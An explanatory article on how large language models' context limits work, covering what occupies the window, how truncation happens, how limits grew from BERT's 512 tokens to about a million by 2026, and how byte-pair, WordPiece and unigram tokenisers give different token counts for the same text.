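# Context limits of large language models: how much long data fits, and how tokenisers change the answer

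## What a context limit is and what counts towards it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces what is likely to come next, one token at a time. A token is often a whole common word, but it can also be part of a word, a punctuation mark, a space or a single character. A model's context limit is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. BERT, which Google released in 2018, had a limit of 512 tokens, roughly a page of print. The leading models of 2026 accept a million or more.

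Before a model reads any text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model works only on these numbers. In *Understand and count tokens*, Google's guide for programmers using its Gemini models, the letter "z" and the word "cat" are one token each, while long words break into several. In IBM's *What is a context window?*, the letter "a" is a token by itself in "Jeff drove a car" and the first of two tokens in "amoral", where the second is "moral". In "cat" it is only part of a token. Strings that seldom occur in ordinary writing break into smaller pieces. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scanning software for malicious code, counts two tokens in "Hello World" and six in the shorter "_0x50e6", a typical name in deliberately scrambled code. Each model family has its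 own tokeniser, so a token count means little unless the reader knows which tokeniser produced it.

The context window is everything the model can take into account at once: its instructions, the input, the earlier turns of a conversation and its own output so far. The context limit is the maximum size of that window, although makers often use "context window" for both. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its documentation for the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. A model can answer questions about *Hamlet* without any of the play in its window, because the play was in its training data. It can use a contract that two firms signed last week only if the contract is in the window. The window also does not persist. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on how language models work, points out that text outside the current request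 is unavailable unless an application has stored it and puts it back.

Attention connects the tokens in the window. When the model processes a token, it compares that token with the earlier ones and gives each a weight, a number for its relevance. It then mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. In "The lid did not fit the jar because it was too wide", the word "it" should draw mostly on "lid" rather than "jar". The model repeats this process in many layers, and again for every token it writes. A token outside the window has no weight, so it cannot affect the answer. The comparisons multiply as the text grows, which increases computing time and memory use. This is a large part of why there is a limit.

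### What shares the window

It is natural to think of the window as room for a document, but the document is only one of its occupants. The others are:

- the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the operator of a service gives the model and that users usually never read
- descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as a web search or a calculator, and whatever those tools return
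- earlier turns of the conversation, from both sides
- hidden reasoning that the model produces before it answers
- the answer

A user may have typed little of what is in the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* illustrates this with a session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. In this session, the user types one sentence asking the agent to fix a login fault. The counts are representative figures that Anthropic chose for the illustration, added up here to the point where the agent reports the fault fixed.

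| What is in the window | Tokens |
|---|---:|
| System prompt | 4,200 |
| The user's and the project's standing instructions | 2,120 |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 680 |
| Tool names and descriptions of optional skills | 570 |
| Details of the computer and folder in use | 280 |
| The user's request | 45 |
| Four source files that the agent reads | 6,900 |
| Search results, test output and other tool messages | 2,020 |
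| Rules that load along with certain files | 670 |
| The agent's own explanations and edits | 2,200 |
| Total | 19,685 |

The request makes up about 0.2 per cent of the total, and 7,850 tokens were in place before the user typed anything. The overhead grows with more tools. Anthropic estimates that the descriptions of 50 tools take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens.

Earlier turns count towards the limit because the model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI describes each request as independent, so to continue a conversation, the application sends the previous messages again with the new one or asks OpenAI's servers to do so. If every exchange adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth request contains about 100,000 tokens. Even programmers can overlook this. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose user messages were short and whose system prompt was 7,000 characters long kept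 getting the error "Your input exceeds the context window of this model". The developer suspected the conversation history and the results of an automatic file search, both of which OpenAI's service added without showing them to the developer.

Reasoning tokens are harder still to track, because many current models don't let the user read them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that these tokens occupy the window and that the company bills for them. Whether they stay in the window on later turns varies by model. Anthropic's service removes the reasoning of past turns from conversations with its older models. With Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Anthropic explains, it keeps that reasoning by default, and the kept tokens count as input on every later turn. The same conversation can therefore fill the windows of two Claude models at different speeds, even if their tokenisers are the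 same. Services charge less for a cached opening passage that a customer sends repeatedly, but the cached tokens still take up the same amount of the window.

Many models also have a separate, much smaller cap on output. OpenAI's specification for GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. Claude models with a million-token window can also write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, but only if the input leaves room. A prompt of 950,000 tokens leaves 50,000 for reasoning and answer together. In Raschka's example of a small model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, reserving 1,500 for the answer leaves at most 6,692 for the input. Because of the output cap, a model can read far more than it can write in one response. GPT-6 Astra can summarise a 500,000-token archive in one response, but it would need at least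 four to translate the archive if the translation were about as long as the original.

### What happens when the input is too long

The simplest outcome of exceeding the limit is an error, which is inconvenient but visible. Anthropic's service refuses the input and returns the message "prompt is too long". OpenAI's does the same by default, according to OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for Ruby programmers.

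An input can fit in the context window but leave too little room for the full answer. Claude models from version 4.5 on accept such a request and write until the window is full, and the service attaches a code that gives the reason for stopping. A program that ignores this code will treat the incomplete answer as complete.

Other systems shorten the input, and they differ in where they cut. OpenAI's service has an optional automatic setting that removes items from the beginning of the conversation. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, an older page for Java programmers, describes the same setting as removing items from the middle, so an application written to that description could lose different text today. OpenAI's service for live voice conversations removes the oldest messages first, according to *Class RealtimeTruncation*. Chat applications can also drop the oldest turn as each new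 one arrives. Claude Code shortens long instruction files by cutting the end of each, and Anthropic advises people who write such files to put the most important instructions near the top.

Cuts may also happen earlier than documented. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the automatic setting reduced anything above about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, on several models with far higher limits. This is one user's observation, and it contradicts OpenAI's description of the setting.

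Some systems split a long input across several requests, and some skip it. If a malware scanner skips long files, an attacker can hide a harmful file by padding it. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran two kinds of malware scanner, each with three language models, on 512 JavaScript files of more than 25,000 tokens. Without special preparation of the files, the scanners analysed only 69.1 to 85.7 per cent of them, depending on the combination of scanner and model.

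Silent cutting is the most troublesome outcome, because the answer may still look sound. Raschka warns about cuts at the start, which can remove an instruction or the first definition in a document. Suppose the first page of a long lease defines "working day" as any day from Monday to Saturday, and clause 40 gives the tenant ten working days to answer a notice. The notice arrives on Monday 1 June, and the tenant asks a model for the deadline. If the whole lease is in the window, the model can count Saturdays and give the correct date, Friday 12 June. If the service has dropped the first page, the model will probably take "working day" in its usual sense of Monday to Friday and answer Monday 15 June. That answer would make the tenant three days late, but the mistake is hard to notice because the model quotes the right clause and counts correctly. A cut at the end could instead remove an amendment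 that had changed ten days to five.

### Long sequential data

The lease is a small example of long sequential data, meaning data whose order matters and which can outgrow the window. Other examples include books, program code, computer event logs, sensor readings, medical histories and the transcripts that agents build up as they work. A rash that appears before a patient takes a new drug needs a different explanation from one that appears afterwards. Shuffling a set of temperature readings preserves their average but destroys the trend. For the same reason, cutting sequential data does more harm than cutting a collection of unrelated items. Losing half of a thousand customer reviews leaves a smaller sample, but the missing half of a medical history may contain the event that explains the rest.

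A single book now usually fits in the context window. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which would put a million tokens at around 2,500 pages. But logs, sensor readings and a living patient's records keep growing while the limit stays fixed. An agent's transcript also grows with every file it opens and every command it runs, and Anthropic's *Manage tool context* warns that tool descriptions and accumulated results can fill the window before the agent finishes its task. Even a single file can be too long. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found harmful code disguised as a list of 1,338,787 whole numbers in a software package that attackers compromised in June 2026. Even at one token per number, the list alone would exceed a million tokens.

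### Four questions in "does it fit?"

People who ask whether their data fits are usually asking several questions at once. Suppose a company wants to give GPT-6 Astra its archive of three million characters of English prose in a single input.

The specification allows the model 922,000 tokens of input, from which the company must subtract its instructions and tool descriptions. This limit doesn't guarantee that the model handles input of that length well. Raschka notes that a developer can sometimes raise the maximum by changing a setting, but that the model may then handle the added length poorly because it wasn't trained on sequences that long.

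Google's rule of thumb for Gemini is about four characters per token, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. If OpenAI's tokeniser behaves similarly, the archive of three million characters comes to 750,000 tokens and fits within the model's context limit. If the archive were log entries that yield only three characters per token, the same number of characters would come to a million tokens and would not fit.

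A model may not accurately use all the text that fits in its context window. Anthropic cautions that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, while IBM associates larger windows with higher accuracy and fewer invented statements. Both can be right, since a larger window helps when it makes room for the passage that holds the answer and may hurt when most of the text in it is irrelevant. Accuracy also depends on the task. A model that accepts the whole archive may be able to find one sentence in it, combine evidence scattered across it, or obey an instruction 700,000 tokens back, yet fail at another of these tasks. Raschka recommends testing such abilities separately.

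OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, it doubles that rate for the entire request and raises the output price by half. An input of 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.72, while one of 273,000 costs $5.46. The archive would cost $15 per question for input alone. Each further question would send the whole archive again, at about $1.50 if OpenAI still had it cached. Anthropic doesn't raise its rates for long inputs on most of its million-token models, so the archive could fit both companies' context windows but be affordable with only one of them.

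## How context limits grew from 512 tokens to millions

In 2018, an archive of three million characters would have been almost 1,500 times BERT's 512-token limit. Limits grew slowly for the next four years, reaching 4,096 tokens with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2022. They then rose almost 500-fold by May 2024, when Google offered a limit of two million tokens. Limits for the leading closed models, which are available only through their makers' services, have since settled near one million tokens.

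### Why BERT stopped at 512

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) capped each input at 512 tokens because of the way the model keeps track of word order and the cost of training it on anything longer. Google trained the model to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, and users then adapted it to tasks such as sorting reviews or finding the answer to a question in a passage.

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so without further information the model could not tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". BERT therefore learns a table of 512 vectors, or lists of numbers, during training, one for each position in the input. If "dog" is the seventh token, the model adds the seventh position vector to the vector for "dog" before the first layer. The table has no vector for position 513, so the model cannot take a 513th token.

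A longer table of position vectors would have needed little space. In the smaller of BERT's two versions, each vector has 768 numbers, so all 512 come to 393,216, less than 0.4 per cent of the model's 110 million parameters. Training the extra positions takes far more computation, because BERT compares every token with every token in the sequence, including itself. A sequence of 128 tokens has 16,384 pairs, while one of 512 tokens, four times as long, has 262,144, or sixteen times as many.

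To reduce this computation, Devlin and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens for 90 per cent of the million training steps. The last 100,000 steps used the full 512 so that the model could learn the vectors for positions 129 to 512, which therefore had a tenth as many training steps as the first 128. Even so, training the larger version took four days on 16 of Google's Cloud TPU machines. The 512-token limit did little harm in the tests of the time, most of which used a sentence, a pair of sentences, or a question with a short passage.

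People with longer documents had to shorten them or split them up. Rickard's blog post *The Context Length Observation* describes splitting as the usual consequence of a small window. Suppose someone wanted BERT to find an answer in a 5,000-token report. If the question took 12 tokens and BERT's input format added three markers, 497 of the 512 tokens were left for the report. The user had to split the report into at least 11 pieces, run the model on each with the same question, and keep the most probable answer.

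This works when one piece contains the whole answer. If page 2 names a supplier and page 9 mentions only that "the supplier" missed a deadline, no single piece has both facts. Overlapping the pieces can keep a sentence whole where a cut would split it, but it cannot join two facts seven pages apart.

### The limits from 2018 to 2025

The table below lists the main steps up to spring 2025. The figures for OpenAI's models up to GPT-4 come from Rickard, and those from Claude 2 onwards come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI rounds its figures, so 130,000 is what makers usually write as 128K. Anyone can download a model marked "open".

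| Model | Maker | Released | Context limit (tokens) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | 2018 | 512 | Open |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 512 | Open |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1,024 | Open |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 2,048 | Closed |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2022 | 4,096 | Closed |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 8,192, later 32,768 | Closed |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 100,000 | Closed |
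| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | November 2023 | 200,000 | Closed |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 2,000,000 | Closed |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 130,000 | Open |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 1,000,000 | Closed |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | Open |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | Closed |

Epoch AI counts four tokens for every three words of English text and ten tokens for every line of code. At that rate, BERT could fit about 380 words and GPT-3 about 1,500, as many as a long newspaper article. Claude 2 could fit 75,000 words, as many as a short novel. A million tokens is about 750,000 words or 100,000 lines of code.

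From GPT-1 to the first GPT-4, each of OpenAI's models doubled the limit of the one before. Rickard proposed that the longest context limits would double every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip roughly does under Moore's law. According to the figures in the same post, limits had already grown faster than that. Later versions of GPT-4 accepted 128,000 tokens, 250 times as many as GPT-1 five years earlier, which is an average doubling time of seven and a half months.

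The scarcity of long training texts was one obstacle to faster growth. Rickard points out that most documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, have fewer than 2,000 tokens. Developers often work around this by training a model on short sequences first and then on longer ones. Meta did so with Code Llama, a programming model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, which it built on the 4,000-token Llama 2. BERT's training had followed the same order on a smaller scale. Newer ways of marking positions also made it easier to extend a finished model's context limit.

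Gemini 1.5 Pro had three limits when Google announced it in February 2024. According to Gartenberg's post on Google's blog, *What is a long context window?* (2024), the standard version accepted 128,000 tokens, a small group of developers and business customers could try a million, and Google's researchers had tested up to 10 million. The previous Gemini had accepted 32,000, and the team had planned for 128,000 until Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, suggested a million as an ambitious goal. Epoch AI's data show a limit of two million tokens three months after the announcement. The date given for a limit can therefore refer to an experiment, a restricted trial or a general release, which may be months or years apart.

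The longer window let models work with material that is much less useful in pieces. In one test, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar manual and example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Translating a sentence may require a verb ending from one chapter and a word-order rule from another, so a model given the manual in 512-token pieces would seldom have everything it needed.

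### Epoch AI's growth estimate

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023. It collected the context limits and release dates of 123 models, selected those whose windows were among the ten longest at release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length over time. The slope of the line gives the yearly growth rate, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale represent multiplication by the same factor.

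The line fits the points fairly well, accounting for 76 per cent of their variation. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data and obtained a 90 per cent confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold growth a year. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore strong, but the estimate of 30-fold a year is approximate.

The selection rule probably makes growth look somewhat faster than it was. Epoch AI's table starts in May 2023, so its first ten models qualified automatically. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, which had windows of about 4,000 tokens when Claude 2 already accepted 100,000. These short windows lower the early end of the line and make it steeper. The record rose from 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to 10 million in April 2025, or about 14-fold a year.

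Much of that rise also depends on one model, Llama 4 Scout. No other model in the table has a window of more than two million tokens, which Gemini 1.5 Pro reached in May 2024. Without Scout, the record would not have risen between then and June 2025, when the table ends.

Most models had context windows far smaller than the record. Windows of about 130,000 tokens were the most common by a wide margin, and only Google, OpenAI, Meta and China's Alibaba had models with windows of a million tokens or more. A user who chose a model for another reason, such as price or programming ability, would often have had a window about an eighth of that size.

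### A plateau near one million

Epoch AI did not predict that the trend it described would continue, but its growth rate is a useful comparison for the following 18 months. At 30-fold a year, a limit of one million tokens in June 2025 would have grown to about 160 million by December 2026. At 10-fold, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would have reached 32 million. The strongest public models of the three leading companies still accept about one million.

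Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that also supplied Epoch AI's window lengths, lists a limit of one million tokens. Anthropic's specification *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same limit for the preceding model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in TrustList's software directory, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, the same as OpenAI specifies for GPT-6 Astra.

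*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of Google's frontier model on 13 October. The model's limit is 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens, according to *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Gemini 4 Neon, the middle model of the same family, also has a million-token window, according to *Gemini 4 Neon* (TrustList, 2026).

The three flagships' context windows differ by at most 5 per cent, though each company counts in its own tokens. Their output limits differ more. Argon's output can be as long as its whole window, although the input and the model's hidden reasoning have to share that window. It could therefore translate the 500,000-token archive in one response, while GPT-6.2 Astra, like its predecessor, would need at least four responses.

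The next table compares these models with earlier ones from the same companies. All of the models are closed. The limits for spring 2025 come from Epoch AI, and those for the models in between come from eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and an Anthropic help page.

| Company | Spring 2025 | In between | Autumn 2026 |
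|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3: 200,000; GPT-4.1: 1,000,000 | GPT-5.2: 400,000 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1,050,000 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1,000,000 | Gemini 3 Pro: 1,000,000 | Gemini 4 Argon: 1,048,576 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 200,000 | Claude Opus 4.7: 1,000,000 | Claude Fable 5.2: 1,000,000 |

Flagship limits levelled off, though Google's fell first. Gemini 2.0 Pro accepted two million tokens in February 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a month later, accepted one million. OpenAI's limits both rose and fell. GPT-4.1 accepted a million tokens in April 2025, but o3, a stronger reasoning model released two days later, accepted only 200,000, and GPT-5.2 accepted 400,000.

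Context limits below the maximum also kept growing. Between spring 2025 and autumn 2026, they rose about fivefold from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra and from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5.2. That is a little under threefold a year, about a tenth of Epoch AI's rate. Three companies now offer a very strong model with a million-token window.

Google had tested 10 million tokens by February 2024, so the plateau does not mark the longest input a model can be made to accept. Computing demands are a likelier explanation. Gartenberg said that even a million tokens was computationally intensive and that work was needed to reduce delays, and Savinov said that 10 million was close to the thermal limit of Google's chips. Makers may also have gained more by improving accuracy within the existing window. By Epoch AI's measure, that accuracy was rising faster than the limits.

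Demand for still longer windows may be weaker than the early growth implied. Machel Reid, a research scientist on the Gemini project, recalled his first reaction to the million-token window: "What do you even use this for?" Some of the largest jobs would not fit in a somewhat longer window anyway. DoNews reports that Gemini 4 Argon helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code. At ten tokens a line, even ten million lines come to 100 million tokens, almost a hundred times Argon's window. The model must have worked on the code in parts, and would still have had to with a window of two or four million tokens.

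Two companies advertise much longer windows. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has had a stated limit of 10 million tokens since April 2025. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a four-million-token model on 2 December. The model uses a form of attention that needs less computation, and the company ranks it slightly below Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models in general ability. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, four million tokens hold about 400,000 lines of code and 10 million hold a million lines.

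### Open-weight models

Among the models in Epoch AI's table, open-weight models reached context windows of 100,000 and one million tokens nine or ten months after closed ones. Claude 2 had a window of 100,000 tokens in July 2023, and the first open-weight model to pass that length was a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 in April 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 models had windows of a million or more in May 2024, and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick reached a million in April 2025. On the same day, Meta released Scout, with a stated limit five times the longest of any closed model in the table.

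Some open-weight models therefore have long stated limits too, but not all of the newer ones do. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* lists a limit of 262,144 tokens for an open-weight model that Google released in April 2026. That is exactly a quarter of Gemini 4 Argon's limit, and only a little more than Claude 2.1 accepted in November 2023. This Gemma has 26 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1, so its limit is weak evidence about the biggest open-weight models of 2026.

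People who run a model themselves may not be able to use its full stated limit, because their computer needs enough memory for the model and everything in its context window. Llama 4 Scout has a stated limit of 10 million tokens, but an ordinary computer will run out of memory long before that. Customers of a closed service can send a million tokens because the company supplies the machines.

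## How a tokeniser cuts text, and why two tokenisers disagree

Two models that both accept a million tokens can hold different amounts of the same text, because each model's tokeniser has its own vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary once, from a large sample of text, before training the model, and most use byte-pair encoding (BPE).

Philip Gage published byte pair encoding (BPE) in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation models then typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not represent any others. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words in German text and found that 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A model can often translate such words from their parts, so the researchers made the parts into tokens.

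### Byte-pair encoding step by step

The algorithm builds a vocabulary in four steps:

1. Split every word of the training text into single characters, which form the starting vocabulary.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs.
3. Join the commonest pair wherever it occurs, and add the joined piece to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

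Suppose the training text consists of "low" five times and "lower" twice, and the maker wants two merges. The pairs l-o and o-w each occur seven times, while w-e and e-r each occur twice. The algorithm breaks the tie by choosing the pair that appeared first, so it joins l and o into "lo". The pair lo-w now occurs seven times, so the second merge produces "low".

To cut new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower" starts as five characters, becomes lo-w-e-r after the first merge, and ends as three tokens, low-e-r, after the second.

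Now suppose another maker trains a tokeniser on "new" five times and "newer" twice, again with two merges. The merges are "ne" and "new". Neither occurs in "lower", which therefore stays at five tokens. This assumes that the starting vocabulary covers the whole alphabet, since the training text contains no l or o.

| Word | Trained on "low" and "lower" | Trained on "new" and "newer" |
|---|---|---|
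| low | low (1 token) | l, o, w (3) |
| lower | low, e, r (3) | l, o, w, e, r (5) |
| newer | n, e, w, e, r (5) | new, e, r (3) |
| slower | s, low, e, r (4) | s, l, o, w, e, r (6) |

Many current tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters. A byte is the basic unit computers use to store text and has 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two, most Chinese characters take three and most emojis take at least four. A vocabulary that starts with all 256 values can represent any text. OpenAI's GPT-2 used this approach, called byte-level BPE, in 2019.

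### WordPiece, unigram and byte fallback

BERT's tokeniser uses WordPiece, which also merges pairs but chooses them differently. According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, WordPiece scores each pair by dividing its frequency by the product of its two parts' frequencies. In the "low" and "lower" text, l and o each occur seven times, always together, so their pair scores 7 ÷ (7 × 7), or about 0.14. The letters e and r each occur twice, also together, so their pair scores 2 ÷ (2 × 2), or 0.5. WordPiece therefore merges "er" first, where BPE merged "lo". After two merges, "lower" is three tokens, as with BPE, but "low", the most common word in the text, still takes at least two. Google never released WordPiece's training code, and in *WordPiece tokenization 算法*, the Chinese edition of the course, Hugging Face calls its account a best guess from published papers.

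Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* that WordPiece first splits new text at spaces and punctuation. Instead of replaying its merges, it then takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, the longest that matches the beginning of the remainder, and so on. "Johanson" may become "johan" and "##son", where ## marks a piece from inside a word. If no entry matches at some point, which a single rare character can cause, WordPiece replaces the entire word with one "unknown" token.

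The unigram method works in the opposite direction, from a large vocabulary to a small one. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced a version that starts with every character and the most frequent longer strings. The algorithm estimates a probability for each entry and calculates how much less probable the training text would become without it. It then discards perhaps a fifth of the entries, those that matter least, but always keeps single characters. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary is small enough.

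To cut a word, the unigram method multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible division and picks the division with the highest product. If "low" has a probability of 0.04, "er" 0.05, "lo" 0.01 and "wer" 0.02, the method cuts "lower" into "low" and "er" (0.002) rather than "lo" and "wer" (0.0002). Kudo shows five ways to cut "Hello World" with a single vocabulary, using between three and six pieces. In Kudo's translation tests, models with BPE and unigram tokenisers scored almost the same. The method is still in use, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a unigram tokeniser with 196,608 tokens for a Japanese family of models.

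Many tokenisers that start from characters use byte fallback to avoid the "unknown" token. They keep the 256 byte values in the vocabulary and spell out any missing character in bytes. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) reports that the vocabulary of GPT-SW3, a Swedish model, was set to cover 99.99 per cent of the characters in its training text, with the rest left to bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) lists Llama 2 and Gemma 3 among the models with byte fallback, while Llama 3 switched to byte-level BPE.

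Byte fallback preserves every character, but it can greatly increase the number of tokens. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports a test of TinyLlama, a small open-weight model, on Odia, an Indian language with its own script. The tokeniser never produced an "unknown" token, so a developer checking only for those would have found nothing wrong. Yet 93.6 per cent of its tokens carried no meaning of their own. Text that falls back to bytes like this can become seventeen times longer in tokens.

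### Why the counts differ

The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" has 28 letters. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that Gemini's tokeniser cuts it into five tokens, GPT-5's into six, and the one used by the first two Llama generations into nine.

Tokenisers disagree partly because they are trained on different text, as in the toy example. Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, reports that GPT-6.1's vocabulary of about 200,000 entries includes "meeting" as a single token, but its Swedish translation, "mötet", was too rare in the training text and is split into "mö" and "tet". The vocabulary of the French company Mistral has about 50 per cent more entries with letters such as é and ç than OpenAI's, but no more with the Nordic letters å, ä and ö. Viking, an open-weight model for Nordic languages, has almost ten times as many entries with these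 Nordic letters, and needs only about 5 per cent more tokens for Swedish than for English.

Even within one language, the texts a tokeniser is trained on affect how many tokens it needs. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish from before 1918, a tokeniser that learned 32,000 tokens from old texts averaged 4.21 bytes per token on other texts of the period. The tokeniser of Bielik, a modern Polish model with a vocabulary of the same size, averaged 3.69 and so needed 14 per cent more tokens. Adding more training text of the wrong kind does not solve the problem. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026) found that training tokenisers on more English brought no consistent improvement on Turkish and program code.

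BPE joins the most common pairs first, so the order of its merges roughly ranks pairs by how often they appeared in the training text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this ranking to estimate how much of a tokeniser's training text is in each language.

Tokenisers also disagree because their vocabularies differ in size. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, GPT-2 about 50,000, Llama 3 128,000 and Gemma 3 262,000. In the toy example, two more merges would create "lowe" and then "lower", reducing the word from three tokens to one. On the old Polish texts, increasing the vocabulary from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the average from 3.08 to 4.21 bytes per token, which reduces the token count by 27 per cent.

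The benefit shrinks as the vocabulary grows, because each new merge joins a rarer pair. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) trained BPE on English web text up to a vocabulary of just over a million. Their figures imply that the average token was about 4.5 bytes long with a vocabulary of 24,000 and 5.1 with a million, so a vocabulary 43 times as large lengthened the average token by only 13 per cent. Larger vocabularies help more with material that a small one barely covers. Erdogan and colleagues found that OpenAI's tokenisers from GPT-2 to GPT-5 needed similar numbers of tokens for English news, but the newer ones needed clearly fewer for program code.

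Tokenisers also disagree because they use different rules to split text before merging begins. BPE normally merges pieces only within the segments these rules create, so text split by the rules stays split, however common the combination is.

- **Digits.** The tokeniser of Salamandra, a multilingual model, always cuts "2025" into four tokens, according to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). One that lets digits merge may need only one or two.
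- **Spaces.** Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it. In Kudo's example, "world" is entry 255 in the vocabulary with its space and entry 12,295 without. Salamandra also has tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so a deeply indented line of code may need one token for its indentation where another tokeniser needs several.
- **Punctuation.** BERT's tokeniser splits at every punctuation mark, which makes "don't" at least three tokens. Others can keep the apostrophe together with the "t".

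Some languages, such as Japanese, do not separate words with spaces. SentencePiece, a widely used program for building tokenisers, therefore treats the space as one more character, as Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* explains.

### What a larger vocabulary costs

Larger vocabularies produce fewer tokens, but every entry needs space in two tables inside the model. The input table holds a vector for each token, which the model looks up when it reads that token. The model uses the output table to score every token in the vocabulary each time it chooses the next one. Doubling the vocabulary doubles the size of both tables and the computation needed for scoring.

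*Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) compares small models that differ only in vocabulary. Prediction quality is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions; lower is better. The share of parameters in the tables is calculated from the paper's figures for vocabulary size and vector length.

| Vocabulary | Parameters (millions) | Share in the two tables | Training time per million bytes (seconds) | Bits per byte |
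|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,192 | 47.3 | 18% | 1.26 | 1.368 |
| 16,384 | 55.7 | 30% | 1.18 | 1.344 |
| 65,536 | 106.0 | 63% | 1.32 | 1.346 |
| 262,144 | 307.3 | 87% | 2.32 | 1.355 |

Quality hardly changed, but training with the largest vocabulary took about twice as long as with the best setting. A bigger model can use a bigger vocabulary, since the tables take up a smaller share of its parameters. But in a model of 2.3 billion parameters with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the tables took up about 1.1 billion parameters, and the model predicted text slightly worse than one with a vocabulary of 65,536.

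Rare tokens are another problem. A model learns what a token means from the passages that contain it, so it learns little about a token that hardly ever appears. BPE can even create tokens that never appear in its own training text after all the merges. In the toy example with four merges, "lowe" is in the vocabulary only as a step towards "lower", because every "lowe" in the training text becomes part of "lower". Sennrich and colleagues found the same with "safeguar", which always merged into "safeguard". If a user later mistypes the word as "safeguar", the tokeniser can produce a token that never appeared in the model's training data.

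### Why a maker might choose more tokens

Some makers accept higher token counts to gain a specific ability. Salamandra's developers split numbers into single digits so that the model would treat all numbers consistently, though they acknowledge that this produces more tokens. Other makers need to divide the vocabulary between languages. Entries that shorten Japanese text leave less room for English ones, so the LLM-jp-4 team tried several mixtures of English, Japanese, Chinese and Korean and compared how well each compressed those languages. A maker may also switch to a tokeniser that produces more tokens, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7.

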